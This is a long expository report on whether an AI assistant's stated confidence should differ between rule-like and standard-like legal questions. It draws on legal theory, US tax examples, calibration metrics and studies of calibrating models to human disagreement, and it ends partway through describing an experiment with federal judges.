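# Should an AI Assistant's Confidence Differ Between Rule-Like and Standard-Like Questions?

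## Rules, standards and stated confidence

Legal theory divides legal commands into rules and standards. A rule, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, settles in advance what counts as compliance. A standard, such as a requirement to drive at a reasonable speed, names a general criterion that someone has to apply later. People now ask AI assistants questions of both kinds, and the assistants indicate how sure they are with a percentage, a word like "probably" or a flat statement.

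Few researchers have measured AI models' stated confidence separately for rule-like and standard-like questions, so most of the evidence on whether it differs, and whether it should, comes from studies with other purposes. Understanding those studies takes some legal theory about what makes a question settled and some machine learning about what it means for a model to be confident.

### When the law gets its content

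*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992), the usual reference, is an economic analysis that distinguishes rules from standards by when they are given content. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts (ex ante), while a court or agency gives a standard its content after people have acted (ex post), when deciding a case. Lawmakers who set a 45 mph limit have already decided which speeds are too fast, but a court or agency applying "reasonable speed" still has to decide that for the particular road, weather and driver.

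*General Characteristics of Rules* (Kaplow, 2012) separates how precise a law is from when its content is set. A tax deduction with five conditions and a phase-out is still a rule if Congress fixed every condition beforehand, while "drive reasonably" is a standard despite being two words long. A hard question is therefore not necessarily standard-like. An assistant can make a mistake in applying a chain of exceptions even when no competent tax lawyer would dispute the outcome.

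Other writers emphasize the kind of thinking required. *The Reasonableness Machine* (Sheppard, 2021) describes standards as norms that use evaluative, even moral, criteria, and notes that these criteria can be read in competing ways, some more rule-like than others. A survey of what people do would largely settle what counts as "reasonable" conduct if the word meant average conduct, but not if it had a moral meaning. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) gives the example of a spill in a grocery store. The law requires reasonable care under the circumstances rather than mopping up within a fixed time, such as three minutes, so someone has to judge what care was reasonable.

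These definitions mostly pick out the same cases, and the working terms here draw on both. A rule-like question is one whose answer follows from criteria fixed in advance, once the facts are known. A standard-like question requires someone to judge how a general criterion applies to the facts. (Older texts need some care. Legal philosophers often say "rule" for any general legal norm, and the essay *How to Do Things with Standards* complains that Ronald Dworkin used "standard" just as broadly.)

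Korobkin (2000), in *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form*, treats rules and standards as the ends of a spectrum. Few laws sit at either end, and a law can move along the spectrum over time. A 65 mph limit stays a rule if judges occasionally excuse a driver who was rushing a sick friend to hospital. If they excuse drivers often and unpredictably, it becomes something like a standard. Precedent can make a standard more like a rule. Suppose landlords must provide "habitable" apartments, and one court finds that an apartment without heat is not habitable. Once later courts rely on that decision to hold that no unheated apartment is habitable, the standard contains a small rule. Korobkin places multi-factor tests between the two ends but closer to standards, because they list the relevant facts without fixing how much weight each one gets.

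Korobkin also explains why lawmakers choose rules or standards. Writing a rule takes a lot of work, which is worthwhile when the same dispute comes up often. Standards suit disputes that are rare or highly varied. This implies that rule-like questions will tend to be the common ones, which many people have already answered in print. A language model may therefore do better on them simply because it has seen more of them, which would complicate research on AI. This is an inference that Korobkin does not discuss.

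### Two tax questions

Two questions from US federal tax law can serve as examples. The first is whether a single person born on January 1, 1961, with an income of $60,000, can claim the extra deduction for older taxpayers for 2025. The federal tax agency, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), describes the deduction in *Additional Deduction for Seniors* (2026). People aged 65 or older by the last day of the tax year can deduct an extra $6,000 for the years 2025 to 2028. The deduction phases out above an income of $75,000 for single filers and $150,000 for couples filing jointly.

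The correct answer is yes. For tax purposes, a person reaches 65 on the day before their 65th birthday, according to the IRS's *Publication 501* (2025), so IRS guidance on 2025 returns offers the deduction to anyone born before January 2, 1961. The question is very rule-like, but it is easy to get wrong because that person's 65th birthday was January 1, 2026, a day after the tax year ended.

The second question is whether an activity that loses money is a business or a hobby. A great deal hangs on it. Taxpayers could once deduct hobby expenses up to the amount of their hobby income, but as Berry (2026), in *Tax Court Doesn't Horse Around in New Hobby Loss Case*, points out, they can no longer deduct them at all. The test comes from a Treasury regulation of 1972, which the eCFR, under *Activity not engaged in for profit defined*, showed as still in force in July 2026. It asks whether the taxpayer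 had the objective of making a profit, and lists nine factors:

- how businesslike the operation is
- the expertise of the taxpayer or advisers
- the time and effort spent
- whether the assets may rise in value
- success in other ventures
- the history of income and losses
- any occasional profits
- the taxpayer's other wealth
- the element of personal pleasure

No single factor is decisive, other facts may count too, and under the regulation one should not simply compare the number of factors on each side.

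In June 2026 the Tax Court ruled against a veterinarian and a teacher who bred and trained horses alongside their full-time jobs and reported losses of about $450,000 over three years. Fox Rothschild's *Horse Breeding and Training Expense Deductions Tax Court Says Neigh* (2026) counts six factors in favor of the IRS, two in favor of the couple and one neutral. The couple's records were handwritten notes and some receipts.

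A Texas cattle rancher named Kolar did better, although his losses look worse. The Journal of Accountancy's *Tax Court allows cattle ranch deductions* reports that he lost more than $2 million over six years, about 77 times his gross receipts from farming and ranching, and had over $2.3 million in oil and gas royalties that the losses could offset. The court found four factors in his favor, three against and two neutral. It accepted that he was rebuilding a run-down ranch through a hurricane, a pandemic and a severe winter storm, and gave weight to his wife's careful bookkeeping. The judge wrote that a decision "involves more than simply tallying the factors". Another ranching family had lost under the same test the year before, with six factors against them (Tardif, *Court determines taxpayer lacked profit motive*).

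Ranchers have both won and lost under the same test, so knowing the text by heart would not have been enough to predict the result. But the facts differed, so the split in outcomes does not prove that experts would have disagreed about any of the cases.

### Core cases and borderline cases

Classifying the senior deduction as a rule and the hobby test as a standard is not enough to determine how confident an assistant should be, because some questions under rules are contested and some under standards are easy.

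The classic demonstration comes from *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly forbids automobiles, but it is unclear whether it forbids bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or airplanes. Hart argued that general words need "a core of settled meaning" for people to communicate with them at all. Around the core is a penumbra, his term for the debatable cases where the word neither obviously applies nor is obviously ruled out. In those cases, whoever applies the rule has to make a decision that the facts do not settle. In this report, a core case is one where a term plainly applies or plainly does not, and a borderline case is one where competent readers may disagree.

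Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, thought that even the core was less secure than this. He imagined some patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. Schauer explains in the *New York University Law Review* that Fuller took Hart to be fixing the core by the ordinary meaning of single words, and offered the truck as a counterexample. A truck is clearly a vehicle in ordinary speech, but it is far from clear that the ban was meant to cover a monument. An ambulance on an emergency call is not among Hart's examples, and it is closer to Fuller's truck than to the roller skates. It is clearly a vehicle, and the doubt, which a dictionary would not reveal, is over whether the rule should apply to it.

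Standards also have clear cases. Someone who drives drunk past a school at 100 miles per hour is driving unreasonably, and a jury would need no more deliberation to find this than to read a speedometer. The question is effectively rule-like on these facts, even though the legal text is a pure standard.

So "rule-like" and "standard-like" describe questions about particular facts, and a single legal text can raise both kinds. The same short law can raise a rule-like question, such as "May I drive my car through the park?", and a standard-like one, such as "May the ambulance come in?"

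The hobby regulation illustrates this unusually well, because the Treasury included six worked examples in it. Two have definite answers. A wealthy man who has published philosophical pamphlets at his own expense for thirty years, nearly always at a loss, is not engaged in the activity for profit. An independent operator who drills for oil on unproven land, with a small chance of a very large return, is engaged in it for profit. In the other four examples, the drafters wrote only that the activity "could be" or "may be" found to fall on one side, or that "it could be determined" to do so. This wording may be partly a drafting habit that leaves room for the court, and nobody should read a probability into it. Still, the Treasury expressed more confidence about some sets of facts than others under the same standard.

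The test also contains a rule whose condition can be checked with arithmetic. For horse activities, a taxpayer is presumed to have a profit motive if gross income exceeded deductions in at least two of the last seven years. Current Federal Tax Developments' *An Analysis of Schumacher v. Commissioner* notes that the veterinarian and the teacher could not use this presumption.

A question's classification can also change over time. Hart remarked that human invention keeps producing new variants of familiar cases. For example, examiners now apply the 1972 factors to YouTubers and Twitch streamers, and Bloomberg Government's *Content Creators Can Pass Business Expense Test Using Paperwork* (2026) calls the fit "poor, but not hopeless". As courts decide more of these cases, some of the doubtful ones will become routine.

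A researcher who tests AI systems and sorts the questions by statute will group the drunk driver with the truly arguable case. If a model sounds equally sure about both, that could reflect a failure to detect the borderline case or a correct reading of the easy one, and the researcher can't tell which from the average confidence.

### How to read a model's confidence

A language model's "confidence" can refer to several measurements. In their survey *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) distinguish a model's confidence in one particular answer from its uncertainty over the whole range of answers it might give. Researchers estimate confidence in a particular answer in three main ways.

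The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask it for a percentage. Researchers can also read the hedging in its prose and turn words like "probably" into numbers. Both methods measure stated confidence, which is what an assistant's user sees. But the model generates the percentage the same way it generates the rest of its text, so a figure of 90% may not correspond to anything inside the model.

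Token probabilities come from the machinery itself. A model writes in small pieces of text called tokens, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer:

p(answer | question) = p(token 1) × p(token 2 | token 1) × …

where every factor also depends on the question. The product shrinks with length. If each token has a probability of 0.9, an answer of three tokens scores 0.73 and one of twenty tokens scores 0.12, even if both make the same claim. Researchers therefore correct for length, or restrict the model to a one-word answer such as "business" or "hobby". Some show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and use the probability the model gives to "true". These methods need access to the model's internals, which is often lacking for commercial systems.

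Measuring agreement across repeated answers needs no such access. The researcher asks the same question twenty times, with some randomness in the model's choice of words, and counts how often each answer appears. If seventeen replies conclude "hobby", the confidence in that answer is 0.85. Answer stability is how consistently the model reaches the same conclusion across these repeats. For longer replies, a person or another program has to decide which differently worded answers mean the same thing. A model that has learned a mistake may repeat it in all twenty replies, which would give the wrong answer a confidence of 1.0.

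The three measurements can give different results for the same question. A model could describe the horse breeders' case as close, yet assign a probability of 0.97 to the word "hobby" and answer "hobby" every time. The probability and the repeated answers would indicate confidence, but the written description, which is the measure the taxpayer reads, would not.

### Calibration

A model's confidence is useful to the extent that it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right. Liu and colleagues call a model perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level c, the expected correctness of the answers it gives with confidence c equals c. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence should be right.

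The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE). Sort the answers into groups with similar confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the size of its group:

ECE = Σ (group size ÷ total) × |accuracy − average confidence|

The Brier score does not require grouping the answers. It is the average squared difference between each answer's stated probability and its outcome (1 if right, 0 if wrong). Lower is better for both measures.

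An invented example shows why it matters which one a study reports. A model answers twenty tax questions. It gets all ten questions about age and dollar thresholds right, and six of the ten about whether an activity is a business or a hobby. In the first case, it states 80% confidence on every question. In the second, it gives the same answers but states 100% on the threshold questions and 60% on the hobby questions.

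| | 80% on everything | 100% and 60% |
|---|---|---|
| ECE, threshold questions | 0.20 | 0 |
| ECE, hobby questions | 0.20 | 0 |
| ECE, all twenty | 0 | 0 |
| Brier score, all twenty | 0.16 | 0.12 |

A model that says 80% throughout is right 16 times out of 20, which is exactly 80%, so its overall ECE is zero. It looks perfectly calibrated while being underconfident on one kind of question and overconfident on the other. The Brier score does pick up the difference. For the uniform model it is (16 × 0.2² + 4 × 0.8²) ÷ 20 = 0.16. For the other model the threshold questions contribute nothing and the hobby questions contribute 6 × 0.4² + 4 × 0.6² = 2.4, which divided by 20 is 0.12. (With only ten questions of each kind, gaps of this size could easily be luck. Real studies need many more.)

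The example's conclusion depends on the assumption that the model is less accurate on the hobby questions. If the model kept getting January 1 birthdays wrong, good calibration would require it to be less sure about the thresholds. The example also assumes an answer key. Liu and colleagues warn that the choice of how to score correctness profoundly affects the results of such experiments. The natural key for the horse breeders is the Tax Court's decision, though it is disputed whether a borderline question has a right answer at all.

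### Two reasons for doubt

A model might report 60% confidence on both tax questions for different reasons. On the senior deduction, it probably has not learned, or does not reliably recall, that the law counts a person as 65 on the day before their 65th birthday. On the horse breeders, it might recall all nine factors and every reported case and still be uncertain, because people with the same knowledge would disagree about the answer.

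Machine learning has a related distinction. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a model's lack of knowledge, and Liu and colleagues note that further training or access to outside documents can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the material, so more knowledge does not remove it. This distinction fits law imperfectly. The survey's main example of an ambiguous question is "What is the capital of this country?", which anyone could answer once told which country. Much legal doubt also comes from missing facts, such as a birth date or how the ranch keeps its books, and the right response is to ask for them. But a borderline case stays doubtful even after the user has supplied every fact.

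A user given only a percentage cannot tell which kind of doubt it reflects, and the remedies differ. Someone unsure about the birthday rule can settle the question in a minute by checking an IRS publication. The owner of a money-losing horse farm may read the regulation and be no nearer to an answer. That owner would benefit more from hearing which facts weigh on each side, and perhaps from starting to keep better books.

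## What a probability means when experts disagree

Suppose a woman breeds ponies at a loss, and an assistant tells her that the activity is a hobby for tax purposes and that it is 70% confident. Had she asked about the senior deduction, the figure would have had one obvious meaning, the chance that the answer is right. On the hobby question it could refer to any of these claims:

- the law, correctly applied to her facts, makes the activity a hobby
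- "hobby" matches the answer key that a researcher will grade with
- the court or official who handles her case will decide that it is a hobby
- 70% of qualified people would call it a hobby

The right probability can differ from one claim to the next even when nobody disputes the evidence. Suppose ten tax lawyers read a taxpayer's file, seven say "hobby" and three say "business", and the whole profession divides the same way. How confident an assistant should be in "hobby" then depends on which claim the probability refers to and on some further assumptions.

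| What the figure refers to | Further assumption | Confidence in "hobby" |
|---|---|---|
| The legally correct answer | One exists, and each lawyer independently has a 70% chance of finding it | 97% |
| The answer key | The key records the majority view | 100% |
| The answer key | One lawyer, picked at random, wrote the key | 70% |
| The court's decision | One judge decides, and judges divide as the lawyers do | 70% |
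| The court's decision | Three such judges vote independently | 78% |
| The share of experts | None | 70% |

The 97% figure assumes that each lawyer is right 70% of the time. The odds start even, and each vote for "hobby" multiplies them by 0.7 ÷ 0.3, while each vote for "business" divides them by the same amount. "Hobby" has four more votes than "business", so the final odds are (7/3)⁴, or about 30 to 1. For the three judges, the chance of at least two votes for "hobby" is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784.

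The 97% is probably too high in practice, because lawyers who learned from the same books will share some mistakes. But the calculation shows that the share of experts who favor an answer, such as 70%, is different from the chance that the answer is right, even if every hard case has a right answer, which some legal philosophers doubt.

### Right answers in hard cases

Ronald Dworkin thought that hard cases have right answers. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dworkin, Ronald (1931–2013)* (1998) calls this thesis "highly controversial". His critics replied that judges often face cases with no right answer and use discretion to decide them. In *No Right Answer?*, Dworkin responded to two versions of this criticism.

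On the first version, there is logical space between "yes" and "no", so it is possible that neither is right. Dworkin answered that many legal concepts tie a person's rights to an official's duty. In the pony case, the court has to allow the losses if the activity is a business and refuse them if it is not, so there is no third result. On the second version, there is no third result, but the law is still too indeterminate for either result to be the right one. Dworkin considered and rejected three arguments for this version, from the vagueness of legal language, from positivism (roughly, the view that law is whatever people with authority have laid down) and from the fact of controversy. He held that cases without a right answer are rare.

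If the rules run out, something else has to supply the right answer. According to Pomona College's lecture notes *Dworkin on Hart*, Hart's judges either apply rules or exercise discretion, while Dworkin's apply either rules or principles. Dworkin imagined an ideal judge, Hercules, who works out the answer alone by making the law the best it can be. *Dworkin, Determinacy and the War on Terror* (Dorf on Law, 2013) points out that Hercules does not need to persuade anyone, because on this view right answers are right however many people believe in them.

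On Dworkin's view, a model's confidence in a hard case is an ordinary probability. The figures for "hobby" and "business" should add up to 100%, and other lawyers' opinions are evidence about the answer but don't make it correct. A model could reasonably put 60% on the minority view if the minority had the better arguments. Such figures are hard to check because a grader can't consult Hercules, only the opinions of lawyers and courts, any of which may be mistaken. Dorf on Law's post similarly objects that Dworkin may be right in theory but that this is largely irrelevant.

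Hart drew the opposite conclusion about the debatable cases in a word's penumbra. In a passage quoted in a University of Oxford Faculty of Law blog post (2024), he wrote that the authority must exercise discretion in such cases and reach a reasonable compromise between conflicting interests, because nobody can treat the question "as if there were one uniquely correct answer to be found". He kept this view after Dworkin attacked it. According to the article *Hart on Judicial Discretion*, in his postscript to the 1994 edition of *The Concept of Law* he still described the law as "indeterminate or incomplete" in places and held that judges have a "limited law-creating discretion" to fill the gaps.

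Hart thought judges' discretion was limited. He denied that law is like a game in which the score is whatever the scorer says, so a judge with discretion is still bound in the core cases. Hart and Dworkin would both want a model to be confident that the drunk driver outside the school is driving unreasonably. They disagree about borderline cases. If Hart is right, such a case has no correct answer until a court decides it, so "70% likely to be the correct answer" refers to nothing before then. The model could instead forecast the decision, report how lawyers divide, or say that the law leaves the matter open. Its forecast need not be 50%, because a judge who is free to decide either way can still be quite predictable.

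The dispute also affects what an AI test measures when researchers use court decisions as the answer key. On Dworkin's view, the key will contain some errors. On Hart's view, a court deciding a borderline case creates an answer that did not exist when the parties went to court, so the test measures both how well a model knows the law and how well it predicts courts.

### Belief without a fact of the matter

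Philosophers of language have a more general version of this problem, which concerns vague words like "rich" and "bald". Suppose Joe is moderately rich, and everyone knows the details of his finances. Timothy Williamson holds that there is still a fact about whether Joe is rich, though nobody can know it. Hartry Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle* (2000), finds this view "beyond belief". He thinks it blurs the difference between questions that have an answer nobody can find, such as certain questions about the interior of a black hole, and questions that have no answer.

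The hobby test seems to raise both questions that have a factual answer and questions that may not. Whether the pony breeder aimed to make a profit is a fact about her mind, even if no court could establish it. But once we have described a shoebox of receipts, there may be no further fact about whether it is a "businesslike" way to keep records.

Field suggests that a rational person's degrees of belief behave differently for questions without an answer. Ordinary probabilities for a claim and its negation add up to 1. In Field's model they can add up to less. He starts with an ordinary probability function P, which he treats as a device for the calculation, and defines the degree of belief Q in a claim as the probability that the claim is determinately true:

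Q(A) = P(determinately A)

Suppose P assigns 0.5 to the farm being determinately a business, 0.2 to its being determinately a hobby and 0.3 to there being no fact of the matter. The degrees of belief are then 0.5 in "business" and 0.2 in "not a business", and the missing 0.3 measures the suspected indeterminacy. Someone certain that the case is borderline should have a degree of belief of 0 in each answer. The degree of belief that the farm either is or is not a business is 1 in both cases, because Field keeps classical logic.

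A model that followed Field would need to give two figures, one for each answer, and on a clearly borderline question both would be close to zero. A single figure would mislead, since a reader told "20% hobby" would naturally infer "80% business".

One of Dietz's objections in *Vagueness and the Conceptual Role of Definite Truth* is that nobody could safely bet with these numbers. A person who sells a $1 bet on "business" for 50 cents and a $1 bet on "not a business" for 20 cents collects 70 cents but has to pay out a dollar whichever is true. A defender of Field might say that bets make no sense on a question with no answer. Dietz replies that this leaves unexplained what the degrees of belief are, if they aren't betting odds.

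Dietz's second objection is more technical, but it affects what a user could learn from the numbers. Using the logic that Field favors, he constructs two sentences for which a believer gives zero credence to both the sentence and its negation. Yet the believer is certain that one of the sentences is indeterminate and gives zero credence to the other being indeterminate. A reader therefore can't reliably infer from low confidence in both a claim and its negation that the question has no answer, and the assistant would have to state that in words.

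The betting objection does not apply if the figure is a forecast of a court's decision. A court that hears the pony case must allow or refuse the losses, so someone can settle a bet on its decision. The probabilities of the possible decisions should therefore add up to 100%, whatever is true about vagueness.

In *Degree supervaluational logic*, Williams (2010) calls Field's view rejectionism, because it requires a person to reject both answers, and develops a rival view. A vague word has many sharpenings, which are ways of making it precise that fit its meaning. On the rival view, a person's confidence in a claim should match the share of sharpenings on which it is true. If Harry counts as bald on half of them, the right degree of belief is 0.5, and it should rise gradually as Harry loses more hair. Many people find this more natural than having zero confidence both that he is bald and that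 he isn't. One drawback Williams reports is that some familiar rules of logic fail. For example, a premise can support each of two conclusions separately without supporting the two together.

For the hobby test, a sharpening might be one permissible way of weighing the nine factors. If the farm is a hobby on 70% of the permissible weightings, the model should give a probability of 70%. This would equal the share of experts who call the farm a hobby if lawyers were spread evenly over the weightings, but they may not be. It is also unclear how to count the weightings, because the regulation fixes no weights and so leaves infinitely many candidates. Williams accepts that any claim to a privileged way of counting an infinite set will be contentious.

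A related proposal covers missing facts as well as vague words. *Degrees of belief, expected and actual* (2017) discusses philosopher Nicholas J. J. Smith's view that "degree of belief is expected truth-value", where truth comes in degrees. Suppose there is an even chance that the breeder's records are thorough, and that "she runs it in a businesslike way" is 0.8 true if they are and 0.4 true if they are not. The degree of belief is then 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. This gives a model a single usable figure, but the user cannot see how much of the doubt would disappear if she sent in the records.

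### Scoring a forecast against divided experts

Training or grading a model requires choosing an outcome to score it against. One option is to pick an expert at random and use that person's opinion as the outcome, which avoids deciding which answer, if any, is right.

Suppose that 70% of experts say "hobby" and the model gives "hobby" a probability of p. Seven times in ten the expert says "hobby" and the squared error is (1 − p)². Otherwise it is p². The expected Brier score is therefore

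0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p²

which rearranges to 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². The second term is zero only when p is 0.70, so that is where the score is lowest. The remaining 0.21 is the cost of the experts' disagreement, and no forecaster can get below it without knowing which expert will answer. A researcher who scores only against the majority answer uses (1 − p)² instead, and gets a very different ranking.

| Stated probability of "hobby" | Expected score, random expert | Score, majority answer |
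|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.09 |
| 0.95 | 0.2725 | 0.0025 |
| 1.00 | 0.30 | 0 |

When experts are closely divided, a model that gives an answer 95% probability scores worse than one that gives it 50%, if the score is based on a randomly chosen expert's answer. If the score is based on the majority answer instead, a model gets a perfect score for complete certainty in that answer and a lower one for reporting the actual split. Training a model on majority answers would therefore teach it to hide disagreement among experts.

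The Brier score is a strictly proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score only by stating the true probabilities of whatever outcome the researcher chose. If that outcome is the ruling of one judge who sides with the IRS in nine out of ten cases like this, the best forecast is a 90% probability of a ruling for the IRS, regardless of how the profession is divided.

### Two kinds of question in one average

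Like the choice of outcome, averaging over rule-like and standard-like questions can hide a problem, as with the twenty tax questions in Section 1. This can happen even when the model makes mistakes on both kinds.

If a model answers 100 rule-like questions with 95% accuracy and 100 standard-like questions with 65% accuracy, it is right on 160 of 200, or 80%. If it states 80% confidence on every question, its overall expected calibration error (ECE) is zero, even though it is 15 points underconfident on the rule-like questions and 15 points overconfident on the standard-like ones.

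| | Brier score, stating 80% | Brier score, stating the group's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-like questions | 0.07 | 0.0475 |
| Standard-like questions | 0.25 | 0.2275 |
| All 200 | 0.16 | 0.1375 |

Giving 80% for every question adds 0.0225 (0.15 squared) to each group's Brier score. The gap between the two groups' scores is much larger, at 0.18, and remains however well the model chooses its probabilities. A researcher who compared the raw scores would mostly be measuring how hard the questions are, and could easily miss the error in confidence.

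Sorting the questions into two groups does not fully solve the problem either, because standards have core cases. Suppose the model is 80% accurate on half of the standard-like questions and 50% accurate on the other half. Stating 65% on all of them gives an ECE of zero within the group, but is again 15 points off on every question. Stating 80% on the first half and 50% on the second would lower the Brier score from 0.2275 to 0.205.

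In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated their results in this way for handwritten digits. They had about six people relabel each image in part of a standard collection. One small network, scored against the original labels, was 94% accurate on images where everyone agreed and 72% accurate on the rest. Pavlovic and colleagues warn that aggregate scores can hide such differences. Legal standards are very different from digits, but sorting questions by measured agreement would work for legal questions too, and the drunk driver would be among the easy ones.

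Whether 65% is the right confidence in the example also depends on the answer key. Suppose experts split 65 to 35 on every standard-like question and the model always picks the majority side. If we grade each answer against a randomly chosen expert, the model is right 65% of the time, and a stated confidence of 65% is perfectly calibrated. If we grade against the majority, the model is always right, and the same stated confidence is 35 points too low.

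### Calibrating models to a range of human answers

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan, Aziz and colleagues, 2022) turned this last point into a general argument and tested it. That paper and later studies of the problem used classifiers, which are models that choose among a few fixed answers. None of these studies tested legal questions or the confidence a chatbot states in words, so applying their results to legal assistants is an inference.

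Baan and colleagues used ChaosNLI, a collection of sentence pairs. For each pair, annotators judge whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Its creators picked pairs on which at most three of five earlier annotators had agreed, then asked 100 people about each one. Baan and colleagues constructed an imaginary "oracle" that knows how the 100 people voted and gives those shares as its probabilities. It seems that any good measure of calibration should give the oracle a perfect score.

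Expected calibration error (ECE) penalizes an oracle that reports the exact split of human opinion. The oracle always favors the majority answer, so its accuracy against the majority is 100%, but its confidence is only the majority's share, which averaged about 75%. Its ECE was therefore 0.25. RoBERTa, an ordinary language model, had a lower ECE of 0.14, so it looked better calibrated than the oracle.

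Baan and colleagues propose checking calibration one question at a time. Their strictest measure is how much probability would have to move between answers for the model's probabilities to match the shares of human votes. An exact match scores 0, and RoBERTa averaged 0.26. To find a realistic target, they also treated random samples of 20 of each question's 100 votes as forecasts, and these came much closer to the full 100 votes than the model did. The method needs many opinions per question, and they acknowledge that it is hard to separate real disagreement from careless answers.

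Developers usually correct overconfidence with a technique called temperature scaling. A classifier first gives each possible answer a raw score, and then turns the scores into probabilities:

p(answer) = e^(score ÷ T) ÷ the sum of e^(score ÷ T) over all answers

T, the temperature, is normally 1. With scores of 2 for "hobby" and 0 for "business", the probability of "hobby" is 88%. Raising T to 2 lowers this to 73%, and reducing T to 0.5 raises it to 98%. Changing T doesn't change the ranking of the answers, so accuracy stays the same. The developer chooses the T that gives the highest probability to the answers in the key on questions held back from training.

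Temperature scaling assumes that each question has one right answer. Suppose experts split 70/30, the answer key lists "hobby", and the model also favors "hobby". Fitting T to this question lowers T and moves the model's confidence toward 100%, whereas matching the experts' split would require a T of about 2.4. When Baan and colleagues applied temperature scaling to RoBERTa, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but its average distance from the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

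Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, show the effect most clearly on artificial data. They generated three clusters of points. In two clusters the labels were certain, and in the middle one each point had a 70% chance of one label and a 30% chance of another. Temperature scaling against the majority label reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 3.25% to 1.11% when measured against that label, but raised it from 6.26% to 9.64% when measured against labels drawn at random from the true distribution. The fitted temperature was 0.62, which made the model more confident, and the remaining error was concentrated in the ambiguous cluster.

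Tao and colleagues then tested two models on each of four collections of real images and texts. They still measured ECE, but they drew the answer counted as correct at random from the annotators' answers, as in the 70/30 calculation above. The table gives the results for one model per collection.

| Collection | ECE with no correction | T fitted to majority answers | T fitted to all answers |
|---|---|---|---|
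| CIFAR-10H (small photographs) | 5.0% | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| ChaosNLI (sentence pairs) | 27.8% | 10.6% | 3.2% |
| ISIC 2019 (skin conditions) | 25.9% | 18.7% | 9.8% |
| DermaMNIST (skin conditions) | 34.6% | 22.3% | 5.1% |

The usual method helped on these data, unlike on the artificial ones, but it left a good deal of overconfidence that a better target would have removed. More flexible corrections did not make up for the wrong target. A method with many more adjustable numbers than temperature scaling did slightly worse than it in seven of the eight tests when Tao and colleagues fitted both to majority answers, and much better in all eight when they fitted it to the full range of answers.

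The two medical rows deserve less weight. Tao and colleagues had no record of how several dermatologists read each image, so they simulated the disagreement from typical rates of confusion between conditions. The simulation assigns as much disagreement to an unusually clear photograph of a melanoma as to an unclear one.

*Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) measured the loss for models of different sizes. The study covered nine combinations of model and dataset: three image classifiers on CIFAR-10H, and three language models on each of two parts of ChaosNLI. For each combination, Dogah fitted one temperature to single labels and another to the human distribution, then compared the two on examples used in neither fit. The comparison used a Brier score against the full human distribution, where a perfect match scores 0.

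The temperature fitted to single labels did worse in all nine cases, by between 0.002 and 0.134. This was expected, because Dogah had chosen the other temperature to minimize this score. The size of the gap is more informative, averaging 0.003 for photographs, where people mostly agree, and 0.079 for the sentence pairs, where they often disagree. Some of this may be because Dogah fitted the two temperatures to different sets of examples.

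Dogah also expected larger models to show larger gaps. They did for photographs and for one part of ChaosNLI. On the other part the order was reversed, but Dogah calls that result inconclusive because the models were only 50–53% accurate there. The largest model had about 340 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards, and Dogah does not extrapolate to the most advanced systems.

Tao and colleagues likewise found, in each of three tests, that the error left after ordinary temperature scaling grew as annotators disagreed more. If legal questions behave the same way, a model whose confidence is corrected against a key with one answer per question will be most overconfident on borderline cases, most of which are probably standard-like. Avoiding this requires changing only the answers used for the correction, not the model itself.

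Collecting those answers may also cost less than it seems. Tao and colleagues found that one opinion per question, from an annotator picked at random, worked about as well as the full distribution, with ECE differing by at most 0.6 percentage points in all eight tests. Individual opinions are noisy, but the noise averages out over thousands of questions when the aim is to set a single temperature. Researchers building a legal benchmark could therefore ask a different, randomly chosen tax lawyer about each question and keep the dissenting answers, instead of following the usual practice of having a panel agree on an answer key. But one opinion per question would not show which questions are disputed, so researchers would need several independent opinions on each question to check whether a model is less confident on the disputed ones.

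## Experiments that compare rules with standards

Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters—Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 US federal judges a car accident case and 50 minutes to decide it, and varied whether a rule or a standard governed it. They wanted to know whether the law influences judges' decisions, and whether a rule does so more than a standard. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, later gave the same case to GPT-5, then one of OpenAI's most advanced models. These two studies are probably the closest to a direct test of how people and models respond to rules and standards, although they compare decisions rather than confidence.

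### Sixty-one judges and one accident

In the case, Beatrice Parker suffers severe injuries in a car that her friend Gary Rodgers is driving. A court has already valued her pain, scarring and lost enjoyment of life at $750,000. Kansas law caps such damages at $250,000 and Nebraska law does not, so the judge must decide which state's law applies.

Klerman and Spamann varied three features of the case, with two versions of each, which makes 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions in all:

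- **The court.** A court in Wyoming must apply the law of the state where the accident happened, which is a rule. A court in South Dakota must apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case, which is a standard.
- **The place of the accident.** It happened in either Kansas or Nebraska, and both friends lived in the other of those two states at the time.
- **The more sympathetic party.** For example, a party might be a paramedic in one version and a drug dealer in another.

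Each judge read one version, along with an earlier judge's findings of fact, a memorandum from each side, and the full text of the cases and statutes that the memoranda cited.

South Dakota's highest court has applied the law of the state where both parties lived, so Klerman and Spamann counted that as the correct answer under the standard. If the accident happened in Kansas, a Wyoming court should apply Kansas law and a South Dakota court should apply Nebraska law. If it happened in Nebraska, the two answers are reversed. A judge who always chose Nebraska law would therefore be right in half of the versions.

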